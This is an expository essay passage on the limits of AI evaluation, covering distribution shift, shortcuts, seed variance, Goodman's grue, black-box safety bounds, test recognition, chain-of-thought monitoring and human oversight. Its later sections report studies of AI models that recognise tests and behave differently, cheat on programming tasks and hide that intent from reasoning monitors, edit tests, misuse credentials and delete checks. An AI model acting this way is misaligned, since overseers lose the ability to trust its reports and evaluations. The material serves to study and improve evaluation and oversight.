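(1 − *r*) × 1% + *r* × 30%.

Testers evaluate a network on 1,000 street images collected in autumn, 10 of which contain snow. The network misclassifies 1% of images without snow and 30% of images with snow, so its overall error rate is about 1.3%. The testers should find about 13 errors and report a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 2.2%. In January, 20% of the images contain snow, and the error rate rises to 6.8%, about three times the top of the interval, although the network does no worse on either kind of image than before. Testing a million autumn images would not have helped, because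 the interval would only have narrowed around 1.3%.

Suppose the testers had counted the snow images separately and found 3 errors in 10. The 95% interval for the snow error rate would then run from about 7% to 65%. That is a useful warning but a poor basis for a forecast, since the January error rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 14%. The calculation also assumes that only the mix of images has changed. It fails if winter brings something absent from the test, or if the right answers change.

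Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes how the data a medical model receives can shift. A hospital may replace its records software, so the same information reaches the model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poor district and bring different illnesses. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to ask their doctors about it, which changes how common the condition is among the patients the model assesses.

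### Ink around a mole

Shift can be especially harmful if a model has learned a shortcut, relying on a feature that only happens to go with the right answer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a case, reported by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer in the photographs. It could even add information, because the doctors may have known things the picture didn't show. But the network was meant to help doctors reach that judgement, before anyone had drawn the marks.

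Suppose that 90% of the cancers and 10% of the harmless moles in a clinic's archive have ink around them. A rule that classifies a mole as cancer whenever there is ink around it is right 90% of the time on the archive and on any test set drawn from it. Among new patients whose moles have no ink around them, the rule classifies every mole as harmless and so misses every cancer.

Ratti points out that shortcuts are hard to anticipate because the feature a model relies on often matches no human concept, though a person can at least see and remove ink.

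Researchers have also tested newer models by removing part of the input. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which six models answered medical questions that each included a short case description and one or more images. When the researchers removed the images, GPT-5's score on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell from 80.9% to 67.6%. Removing the images had very different effects on other models with similar scores on the full questions. On questions from another journal, *JAMA*, scores remained fairly stable without the images. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan. The models did not necessarily use shortcuts, since the text may legitimately contain the answer.

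### Models that tie on the test

In the ink example, the training data favour the shortcut, so engineers could expect the same fault each time they trained the network. D'Amour and colleagues focused on faults that vary between training runs. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but may behave differently elsewhere.

One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this rate, not β and *D* separately. A rate of 0.2 fits both a ten-day infection with β = 0.3 and a two-day infection with β = 0.7. In the standard model, the ten-day infection peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, and the two-day infection with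 less than 5%. A program that fits only the early counts will return one answer or the other depending on where its search begins.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did not clearly predict its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

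The copies lost about 56 points of accuracy on average, and each lost far more than changing the seed added or removed, so most of the loss came from ordinary distribution shift. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, lost less, but its accuracy still varied much more on some altered pictures than on the standard test.

They found a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test, and the small number of those images did not easily explain the difference. Someone buying one of these models for a clinic with that type of camera could not have told from the standard test which copy to choose.

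### Evidence from newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the problem persists, though its size varies greatly. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical-imaging models in groups of 50 that differed only in some of their starting weights. In the main experiments, the statistical test could not distinguish the models within a group, except for two models in one group. Yet the share of cases on which models in a group disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood-cell models to 50% for one group of breast-ultrasound models.

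The 50% figure sounds worse than it is, because a case counted as unstable if even one of the 50 models gave a different prediction. Some models may also have appeared tied only because the tests were small. In one group, accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points, and a larger test might have separated the models. Larger networks' predictions varied less when the networks were also more accurate, but otherwise size made little difference.

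*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs, each with a different random seed, of a speech-recognition system built on a language model. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on speech like the training data, but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The run that scored best on the familiar speech scored worst on Common Voice.

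Training the same model again with a different random seed can leave some behaviour stable while other behaviour varies widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and repeated one training run with three seeds. All three versions reasoned in Greek every time, at similar length, but the share of questions on which they never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Changing the seed also affected accuracy more than any change to the data or training method the researchers had tried, which invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

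Even small disagreements between training runs can matter when developers compare models. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), results for only 6.2% of test items changed with the seed. Extra training examples appeared to improve the model, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, but the improvement vanished when the researchers retrained the model with new seeds. The interval had accounted only for chance in which items were in the test.

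In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) compare medical-imaging models by adding the variance from each model's seed to the ordinary sampling variance. If each seed contributes a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of at least √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points, however large the test. Even in a very large test, one model must then lead by about 2.3 points to bring the chance that the other is actually better below 5%. In tests of realistic size, it must lead by more than 3 points. They took the 1-point figure from small datasets and expect less variation on larger ones.

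Scale also seems to make language models more consistent across training runs, at least with common material. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds became more alike late in training, while small ones never did. The models agreed more reliably about frequent words than about rare ones.

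These findings make it risky to extend a bound on one network's error rate to new conditions, or to the next network that the same engineers train. They don't weaken the bound for the original network under its test conditions, because its seed is already fixed.

### After an update

A company that notices a shift will often retrain its model, which makes part of its evidence obsolete. Engineers can quickly run the new network on the old test images, but the test is no longer fair if they added the missed wires from those images to the training data. They can still use their list of difficult conditions to decide what to test again.

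More data does not guarantee a better model. Hatherley cites research in which adding data sometimes reduced overall accuracy or worsened results for the group whose results were already the worst.

Hatherley is mainly concerned with how updates affect users. A doctor who works with a diagnostic model for a year learns when to rely on it. After an update, the model may give a different diagnosis for a patient with the same symptoms and history as an earlier one. The doctor could also see this difference between two hospitals that retrain their copies on local patients. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" to mean that even experts cannot tell, by inspection, why the new version gives a different output for the same input. Bansal and colleagues, whom Hatherley cites, found in 2019 that updates can sharply reduce the accuracy of people and models working together until the people adjust.

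An update can lower a system's error rate and still introduce errors that users have no experience of. Suppose the old version makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the new one makes 10. If all 10 are among the old 20, users face no new failures. If all 10 are in cases that the old version got right, users face 10 unfamiliar failures. Developers can measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. The score is 100% if all the errors are old and 970/980, or about 99%, if they are all new. Training for a high score usually reduces the gain in accuracy.

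Developers could also issue "update cards" that list changes in a model's accuracy and known weaknesses. Hatherley doubts that these would help a doctor much with a particular patient, and thinks that developers who update every other day could hardly keep them current.

This worry might seem to apply a double standard, since human experts also change their minds and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, and that a model can affect millions of decisions at once. I find the point about scale more convincing, because people's explanations of their own judgements can be unreliable, while a colleague who changes their mind mostly affects their own patients.

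Update opacity also matters for the drone company, even though its detector works without a user beside it. After an update, a flight manager may still ground the fleet at dusk to guard against a weakness the new detector no longer has, and may not know that the new detector misses more wires at noon.

### Stress tests and limits on use

Stress tests look for such weaknesses deliberately. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds:

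- Stratified tests count errors separately for different groups of cases, such as patients with different skin types.
- Shifted tests use cases that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as images from a new camera.
- Contrastive tests alter an input and check whether the output changes when it should not. Erasing the ink from a photograph of a mole would be one.

These tests can reveal a lot, but only about conditions that someone thought to try. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, doing well on one kind of altered picture did not clearly predict doing well on another. A company that trains 50 copies and keeps the one with the best stress-test score needs to retest it on new cases, because part of that score is probably luck. Stress tests are also less informative about a model that can detect when it is being tested.

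Disagreement between models can suggest where to look for errors. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) proposes ranking groups of patients by a combination of clinical severity and how much comparable models disagree about them. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models at once and having a human expert take over cases on which they disagree. This improved accuracy and stability in their experiments, but it cannot catch a mistake that all the models share. For example, fifty networks trained on inked photographs might well agree with one another even when they are wrong.

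A company can also restrict the system to conditions that its test covered. If the agreed limit for the pedestrian classifier is a 3% error rate, snow can appear in up to about 7% of its images, because 1% + 0.07 × 29% is roughly 3%. But that calculation uses a 30% error rate for snow, which the testers estimated from ten images. If the true rate is 65%, snow can appear in only about 3% of images. The company would do better to collect several hundred snow images before setting the limit, or to switch the classifier off whenever it snows.

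### Alarms and missing answers

Shewhart's control limits give a company some protection against unforeseen changes. A normal week has about 20 misses, so the drone company's engineers investigate any week with more than 33. If the miss rate doubles, they have about an 85% chance of getting an alarm in the first week.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the average rises to 30 misses a week, only about one week in four exceeds the limit, so detection takes four weeks on average, during which the fleet misses about 40 more obstacles than usual. If it rises to 25, detection takes 20 weeks on average and the fleet misses about 100 more, so the smaller change does more harm before anyone notices it. The engineers could investigate any week with more than 29 misses, which would cut the 20 weeks to five or six, but they would then get a false alarm about once a year instead of once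 in seven years.

This also assumes that they find every miss by reviewing the flight recordings. If they have time for only a tenth of the recordings, they will normally find 2 misses a week, and a limit set the same way would be 6. A 50% rise in the miss rate would then take about 30 weeks to detect on average, instead of 4.

In other fields, predictions can be checked only long after they are made. A court that uses a model to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years may have to wait two years to confirm that a prediction of no arrest was correct. By then the population, the police and the model may all have changed.

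Companies can get an earlier warning by monitoring the inputs, which they can do without knowing the right answers. An alarm on the share of images with snow could have alerted the car company almost as soon as winter began. But an input alarm may go off for harmless changes, and it will not go off if the right answers change while the inputs look the same.

Sometimes there is no settled right answer to check a model's predictions against. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which has no universally agreed definition or diagnostic test. A hospital can track how often its model predicts sepsis, but doctors who disagree about which patients had it may also disagree about whether the model's error rate has risen.

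## Why good outcomes do not reveal the rule behind them

Even if doctors agreed on who has sepsis, and a model had identified every case correctly for ten years, that record would not show which decision rule the model follows. Many rules give the same outputs for all those patients but different outputs for the next one. Philosophers studied this problem long before large neural networks existed. It limits what people can learn from outcome evidence, which is evidence only of what a system did.

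### Grue and quus

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. These emeralds therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first claim implies that any emerald not examined before the date is green, while the second implies that it is blue. No emerald has to change colour for the second claim to be true.

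Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His example involves someone who has never added a number as large as 57. He defines "quus" as an operation that gives *x* + *y* when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum this person has done fits both plus and quus. The two rules differ on 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.

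Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means plus, and his imaginary sceptic argues that no fact about the person does. A trained network is less mysterious because its weights fix its scores for every input, and anyone can enter 68 and 57 and see the output, though nobody can test every input. If the output is 5, the weights alone don't show whether the network computed quus correctly or added incorrectly. To call 5 a mistake, people need a specification, or at least a shared idea of what the network is for.

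The drone company has the same problem. Its detector's rule could be to report wires, or to report wires unless frost covers them. If no drone has ever encountered a frosted wire, the flight records fit both rules equally well.

Collecting more records of wires without frost would not help distinguish the two rules. Suppose an engineer initially thinks the plain rule is 1,000 times more probable than the frost rule. By Bayes' theorem, each observation multiplies those odds by its probability under the plain rule divided by its probability under the frost rule. For a wire without frost, the two probabilities are equal, so the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after a million such wires. The engineer's confidence about frosted wires may be reasonable, but it comes entirely from the initial odds and not from the test.

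### What simplicity can and cannot do

Goodman argued that how complicated a rule is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. If so, a preference for simpler rules does not by itself rule out grue or quus. Let "bleen" mean blue if someone examines the object before the date, and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen if not", so to them green would be the property whose definition mentions a date.

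Computer scientists measure simplicity more exactly, by the length of the shortest program that computes a rule. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by no more than a fixed amount, however long the programs are, so a rule with a very short program ranks ahead of one with a very long program in any language. But a rule like quus needs only one more condition than addition, and when the difference is that small, switching languages can reverse the ranking.

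Goodman's solution was to trust words that people have used successfully in past predictions, such as "green", over words with no such history, such as "grue". This solution doesn't carry over well to neural networks, because they construct their own features during training, and people often have no words for those features.

Simplicity still helps in practice. If training picked at random among all the rules that fit its examples, networks would do no better than chance on new cases, and they usually do far better. Training must therefore favour some rules over others, and the favoured ones tend to treat similar cases alike. This makes an arbitrary exception like the one in quus less likely. A preference for simple rules gives much less protection against shortcuts, because a shortcut may be simpler than the rule people wanted. "Ink means cancer", for example, is easier to state than any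 description of a melanoma. Training also doesn't always settle on the same rule, since networks that differ only in their random seed can score equally on a test and behave differently on other cases.

### How wrong a clean test can be

Grue and quus show that a good record can mislead, but not by how much. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates a lower bound on the worst-case error when an evaluator estimates a model's risk from its inputs and outputs alone. Risk here means the average harm the model will do in use, on a scale from 0 to 1.

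The argument compares a safe model with one that gives exactly the same outputs except under a certain condition, when it misbehaves. That condition holds in a share ε of test cases and a larger share δ of cases in actual use. If *L* is the difference between the average harm when the condition holds and when it doesn't, the two models' risks differ by δ*L*. A coin toss decides which model the evaluator gets.

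1. The evaluator runs *m* test cases, drawn at random. The chance that the condition never comes up is (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. If it never comes up, both models produce the same record, and the evaluator has no way to tell them apart.
3. Whatever estimate the evaluator then gives, it will be on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks half the time. When that happens, it is off by at least half the gap, δ*L*/2.
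4. The expected error is therefore at least ½ × δ*L*/2 × (1 − ε)ᵐ, or (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is an average over the two models, so the expected error for at least one of them must be that large or larger. No method of analysing the results can avoid this.

Suppose the condition occurs in one in a million test cases but one in ten cases in use, and the second model always does the worst possible harm when the condition occurs and no harm otherwise. Then ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.1 and *L* = 1. A test of 100,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of including the condition at least once. The formula gives an expected error of at least (0.1/4) × 0.905, or about 0.023, when the true risk is either 0 or 0.1.

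By the 3/*p* rule, 100,000 cases without a failure justify the claim that the failure rate under test conditions is below 3 in 100,000. Here the claim would be true, since the rate in the test is one in a million, but the rate in use would be one in ten.

Lengthening the test to 3 million cases raises the chance of meeting the condition to about 95% and lowers the minimum error to roughly 0.001. But if someone correctly guesses the condition and puts it into a tenth of the test cases, about 30 cases are enough for the same 95% chance, a hundred-thousandth as many.

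The formula describes a worst case, because Srivastava chose the unsafe model to be as hard to detect as possible. Srivastava points out that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain any such condition, but the theorem does show that a clean record cannot prove there isn't one. The condition can also be something ordinary, such as snow, which is one of Srivastava's examples.

Srivastava shows that choosing each question based on earlier answers need not help evaluators. If the inputs that meet the condition are scattered at random, *m* questions have at most an *m*ε chance of including one, however the evaluator chooses them. But such inputs will, on average, be as rare in use as in the test, so the guaranteed error shrinks to (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), about 2 in 10 million with the same numbers. Real failures also tend to cluster, so an evaluator who finds one harmful answer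 may find many more by varying the request that produced it. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, however, there are models whose unsafe behaviour no evaluator with realistic computing power could find by questioning them.

Srivastava is more hopeful about looking inside the model. If a probe of its internal activity can indicate whether the hidden condition holds, the evaluator no longer has to wait for the model to misbehave. This result assumes that the condition is a plain yes or no, that the evaluator already knows how often the probe is wrong in each direction, and that the evaluator has random samples from actual use, which developers usually lack before release. An evaluator who had those samples and could judge the outputs might count the failures directly instead of using the probe.

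The proof of that result also contains a mistake, because its correction for the probe's errors does not work in general. Suppose the condition holds in a tenth of cases and always causes the worst harm, scored as 1, while the other cases cause none. Suppose also that the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the condition holds. The correction then puts the average harm under the condition at about 0.56 instead of 1. A good probe could still help, but the paper's sample sizes are unreliable. The bound for random testing does not depend on this part of the proof.

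### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators of language models worry most that a model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. A model that behaved well when it recognised a test and badly otherwise would have a low ε and a δ close to 1.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, showed each one to a model, and asked up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. They scored 12 models by AUC, here the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

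The choice of transcripts may explain part of this result. Three quarters of the test transcripts were chats, compared with just over half of the real ones, and the rest were mostly longer coding sessions. But a model that called every chat a test and everything else real would score only about 0.60, so the choice of transcripts can't explain most of the result.

Even 0.89 falls some way short of reliable recognition, which limits how far a model could exploit it. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a situation looks real, and one test in ten looks real to it. Then ε is 0.1, and about 30 independent tests would have a 95% chance of catching it. If only one test in 10,000 looked real, evaluators would need about 30,000 tests. A clean result therefore becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests, and the models in this study were not the newest even in late 2026. In *Gemini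 4 Argon*, thezvi describes test recognition as much higher in that model, which Google introduced in October, than in earlier Gemini models, but describes mixed evidence on how much it affects the results.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so they measured whether models can recognize a test, but not whether they consider the question unprompted. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search that text for remarks about being in a test. Li and colleagues mention that Anthropic recorded a rise in such remarks from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

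Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published the most direct comparison of tests with real use on 3 November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs but only 4.6–23.5% of the real cases.

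Surprisingly, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen think the model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether it recognised the test. The model respected the warning in 61.3% of runs where its reasoning identified the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% of runs where its reasoning took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, perhaps because the warning then looked like part of the attack.

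This is only a correlation, and some scenarios may have been more confusing than others. Hsu and Arnesen also say they matched test cases with real ones only approximately. Still, the result rules out a simple correction. Evaluators could add a safety margin to every score if tests always made models look better than they are, but here the same kind of recognition made the models look worse.

Other experiments found the effect that evaluators usually fear, in which models behave better when they think they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking rules. In their tests, these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also referred to testing more explicitly in their written reasoning. When the researchers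 removed those references, covert actions increased, and when they added some, covert actions decreased. As The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* explains, part of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

The research doesn't all agree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being in a test had little effect on what the models did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model can have one without the others.

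A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it in its written output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that could distinguish test prompts from real ones using internal activity in each of the six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe's success does not show that the models use this information.

### How evaluators correct for recognition

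The most common remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from transcripts of its own staff's work with the models and supports them with realistic computer systems, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may still recognise tests more often than it has measured, so it does not rest its safety case on behavioural tests alone. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so evaluators have to keep rebuilding test environments.

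Measurements of how well models recognise tests are also prone to error. Li and colleagues found that all the models they tried rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations, and could change which model appeared best at recognising tests. They recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the model being tested. Where none exist, they rescale the ratings to bring the groups closer together. They also choose the questions separately for each model, because a fixed set can understate a model's ability by up to 0.08 AUC.

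Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity. In 2025, a team led by Hua trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test, then adjusted its activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. The experiment is encouraging because the team already knew how the model behaved with real users, so they could check whether the adjustment worked. Evaluators of an ordinary model would not know how it behaves outside tests, so they could not check the adjustment in the same way.

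OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with audits in which other AI agents use large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. The audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task and deleted checks that stood in their way. But RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) points out that the results depend on how much access and computing power the auditors have, and do not show how often such misbehaviour occurs in practice. The audits are therefore better for finding unsuspected conditions than for estimating risk.

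Sometimes no correction can make weak evidence usable. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This seems the right decision when a test cannot distinguish a model that generally behaves well from one that does so only when it recognises a test.

### Judging the process

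Process evidence, which shows how a system arrived at an output, can distinguish between rules that fit the same observed outcomes. For numbers below 57, a teacher cannot tell from a pupil's answers alone whether the pupil is using plus or quus. But if the pupil begins each sum by checking whether either number is 57 or more, a teacher who sees the working can tell after one sum.

Interpretability tools offer one kind of evidence about a network's process, and its written reasoning offers another that anyone can read. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety team says it believes its work has helped persuade other companies that this reasoning is worth preserving. Models have sometimes stated in their reasoning that they were about to cheat. An evaluator can learn more from one such statement than from thousands of acceptable outputs, because it shows what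 the model will do in cases those outputs never covered.

However, the model writes this text itself and may leave out what determined its answer. In April 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about how to answer test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). This measure may be too harsh, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, as Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

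Reading a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records in which another, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules of a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only the actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference. A plausible justification in the reasoning may have made a violation look acceptable, or the two models may fail to notice the same problems because they come from the same family. Exame adds that in other experiments, the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

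Older models, at least, seemed unable to change their reasoning at will. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study of 13 of them by OpenAI and several universities. When told to avoid certain words in their reasoning or to write it in a different style, the models succeeded between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time. This is reassuring about models from 2025 and early 2026. But thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, though it then performs worse on hard tasks.

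### When training reaches the reasoning

Evidence of how a system reaches its decisions is most useful when nobody has trained the system to produce it. OpenAI researchers used one model to read the reasoning of another that was cheating on programming tasks, and penalised the cheating that the reasoning revealed. The second model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, as Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* explains.

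Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of every 1,000 tasks, and 90 of those shortcuts appear in its written reasoning. Developers then penalise the shortcuts that appear there, and afterwards the model takes 80 per 1,000 tasks, of which 50 appear in the reasoning. The number that appear has fallen by 44%, but the total has fallen by only 20%. A supervisor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed one shortcut in ten before the penalty and three in eight afterwards.

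The model's reasoning still tells the supervisor something after the penalty. If the model never mentions a shortcut that it didn't take, a task whose reasoning mentions none had about a 1.1% chance of containing one before the penalty and has about a 3.2% chance afterwards. Both are well below the model's overall rate of shortcuts. But the remaining risk is almost three times as high, and a supervisor who measured the monitor's accuracy only before the penalty would not know this.

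Goodman's problem explains why the penalty could have this effect. "Take no shortcuts" and "mention no shortcuts" are different rules, but a model can follow either one to avoid a penalty that depends on what the text contains. The training signal was the same for both rules, just as the green emeralds observed so far fit both "green" and "grue." The developers had turned the reasoning into one more outcome by scoring it. The same would apply to an internal probe if developers trained a model until the probe stopped detecting anything.

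Developers have to act when they find cheating in a model's reasoning. In a passage of its safety report that thezvi quotes, Google describes a compromise: it uses its monitors to find weaknesses in training tasks and fixes those, but avoids training directly against the monitors or using their output as a reward. For example, if a model can pass a programming task by editing the tests, engineers can block access to the tests, which removes the opportunity to cheat without rewarding the model for omitting cheating from its reasoning.

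thezvi suspects that indirect pressure may still be making models' written reasoning harder to monitor, even where developers avoid deliberately training on it. A company's policy is also evidence only of what it meant to do, since training could penalize the reasoning by mistake. An inspector relying on a model's written reasoning therefore needs records of the rewards and penalties in the training run, and a new measurement of how many known shortcuts the reasoning fails to mention.

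## Whether human supervisors catch the errors

When neither tests nor inspection can rule out a serious failure, the usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person watches the system run and corrects or stops it. Oversight makes a system safer only if that person notices errors and responds to them correctly. Experiments suggest that people often fail to do this, though they do better under some conditions.

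### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone too bored or exhausted to pay attention cannot.
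- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job. If the drone company hires someone to watch the fleet's cameras and take over when the obstacle detector misses a wire, that supervisor needs to see the camera picture, because a list of detected obstacles will not include the missed wire. They also need enough time to act, the skill to fly a drone by hand, and the authority to land one without asking permission. And they need some reason to doubt the detector when it misses something, since it misses only about 20 of the 10,000 obstacles the fleet meets each week.

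The way a company organises the job can make human oversight less effective. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must also check the hiring software for unfairness. If correcting an unfair result means interviewing candidates who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. They also suggest that people who have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but may let a doubtful output pass if they must write a report after every override.

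A supervisor without real authority may still get the blame. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes this using the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. People in this position may not feel responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than those who had one. Such a supervisor can hardly satisfy the tracing condition.

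### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a good machine can be harder than doing the task manually. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are the rare and abnormal cases.

Operators who monitor an automatic controller gradually lose the skills they need to take over from it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot in both directions. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced again. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. They also lack a feel for the current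 state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but an emergency doesn't allow time for that.

According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do, since they have no good standard for judging those decisions.

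Bainbridge recommended that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with. This advice is hard to apply to a large neural network, because even its engineers can't state its decision rule. It is more feasible to give operators regular practice, either by having them run the process by hand for part of each shift or by training them on a simulator. Airlines, for example, encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally. But a simulator can't prepare operators for specific faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

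*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) makes a similar argument about medicine. Diagnostic software does best on common conditions, so automating the routine cases leaves doctors with the hardest ones, while their expertise declines. The paper doesn't measure these effects, but its argument shows why a hospital can't assume that its doctors will remain as good at checking the software as they were when it arrived.

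Reliable systems also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. This is partly reasonable, since people with other work to do should spend less time checking something that is nearly always right. But the bias can be dangerous even when the error is in plain view. In a Volvo experiment mentioned in The Straits Times, almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

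### Forty heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a diagnostic system breaks down. Its 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians working under supervision, and 11 more experienced doctors.

Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system. The instructions said that the system had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but the researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the on-screen images of each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was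 wrong.

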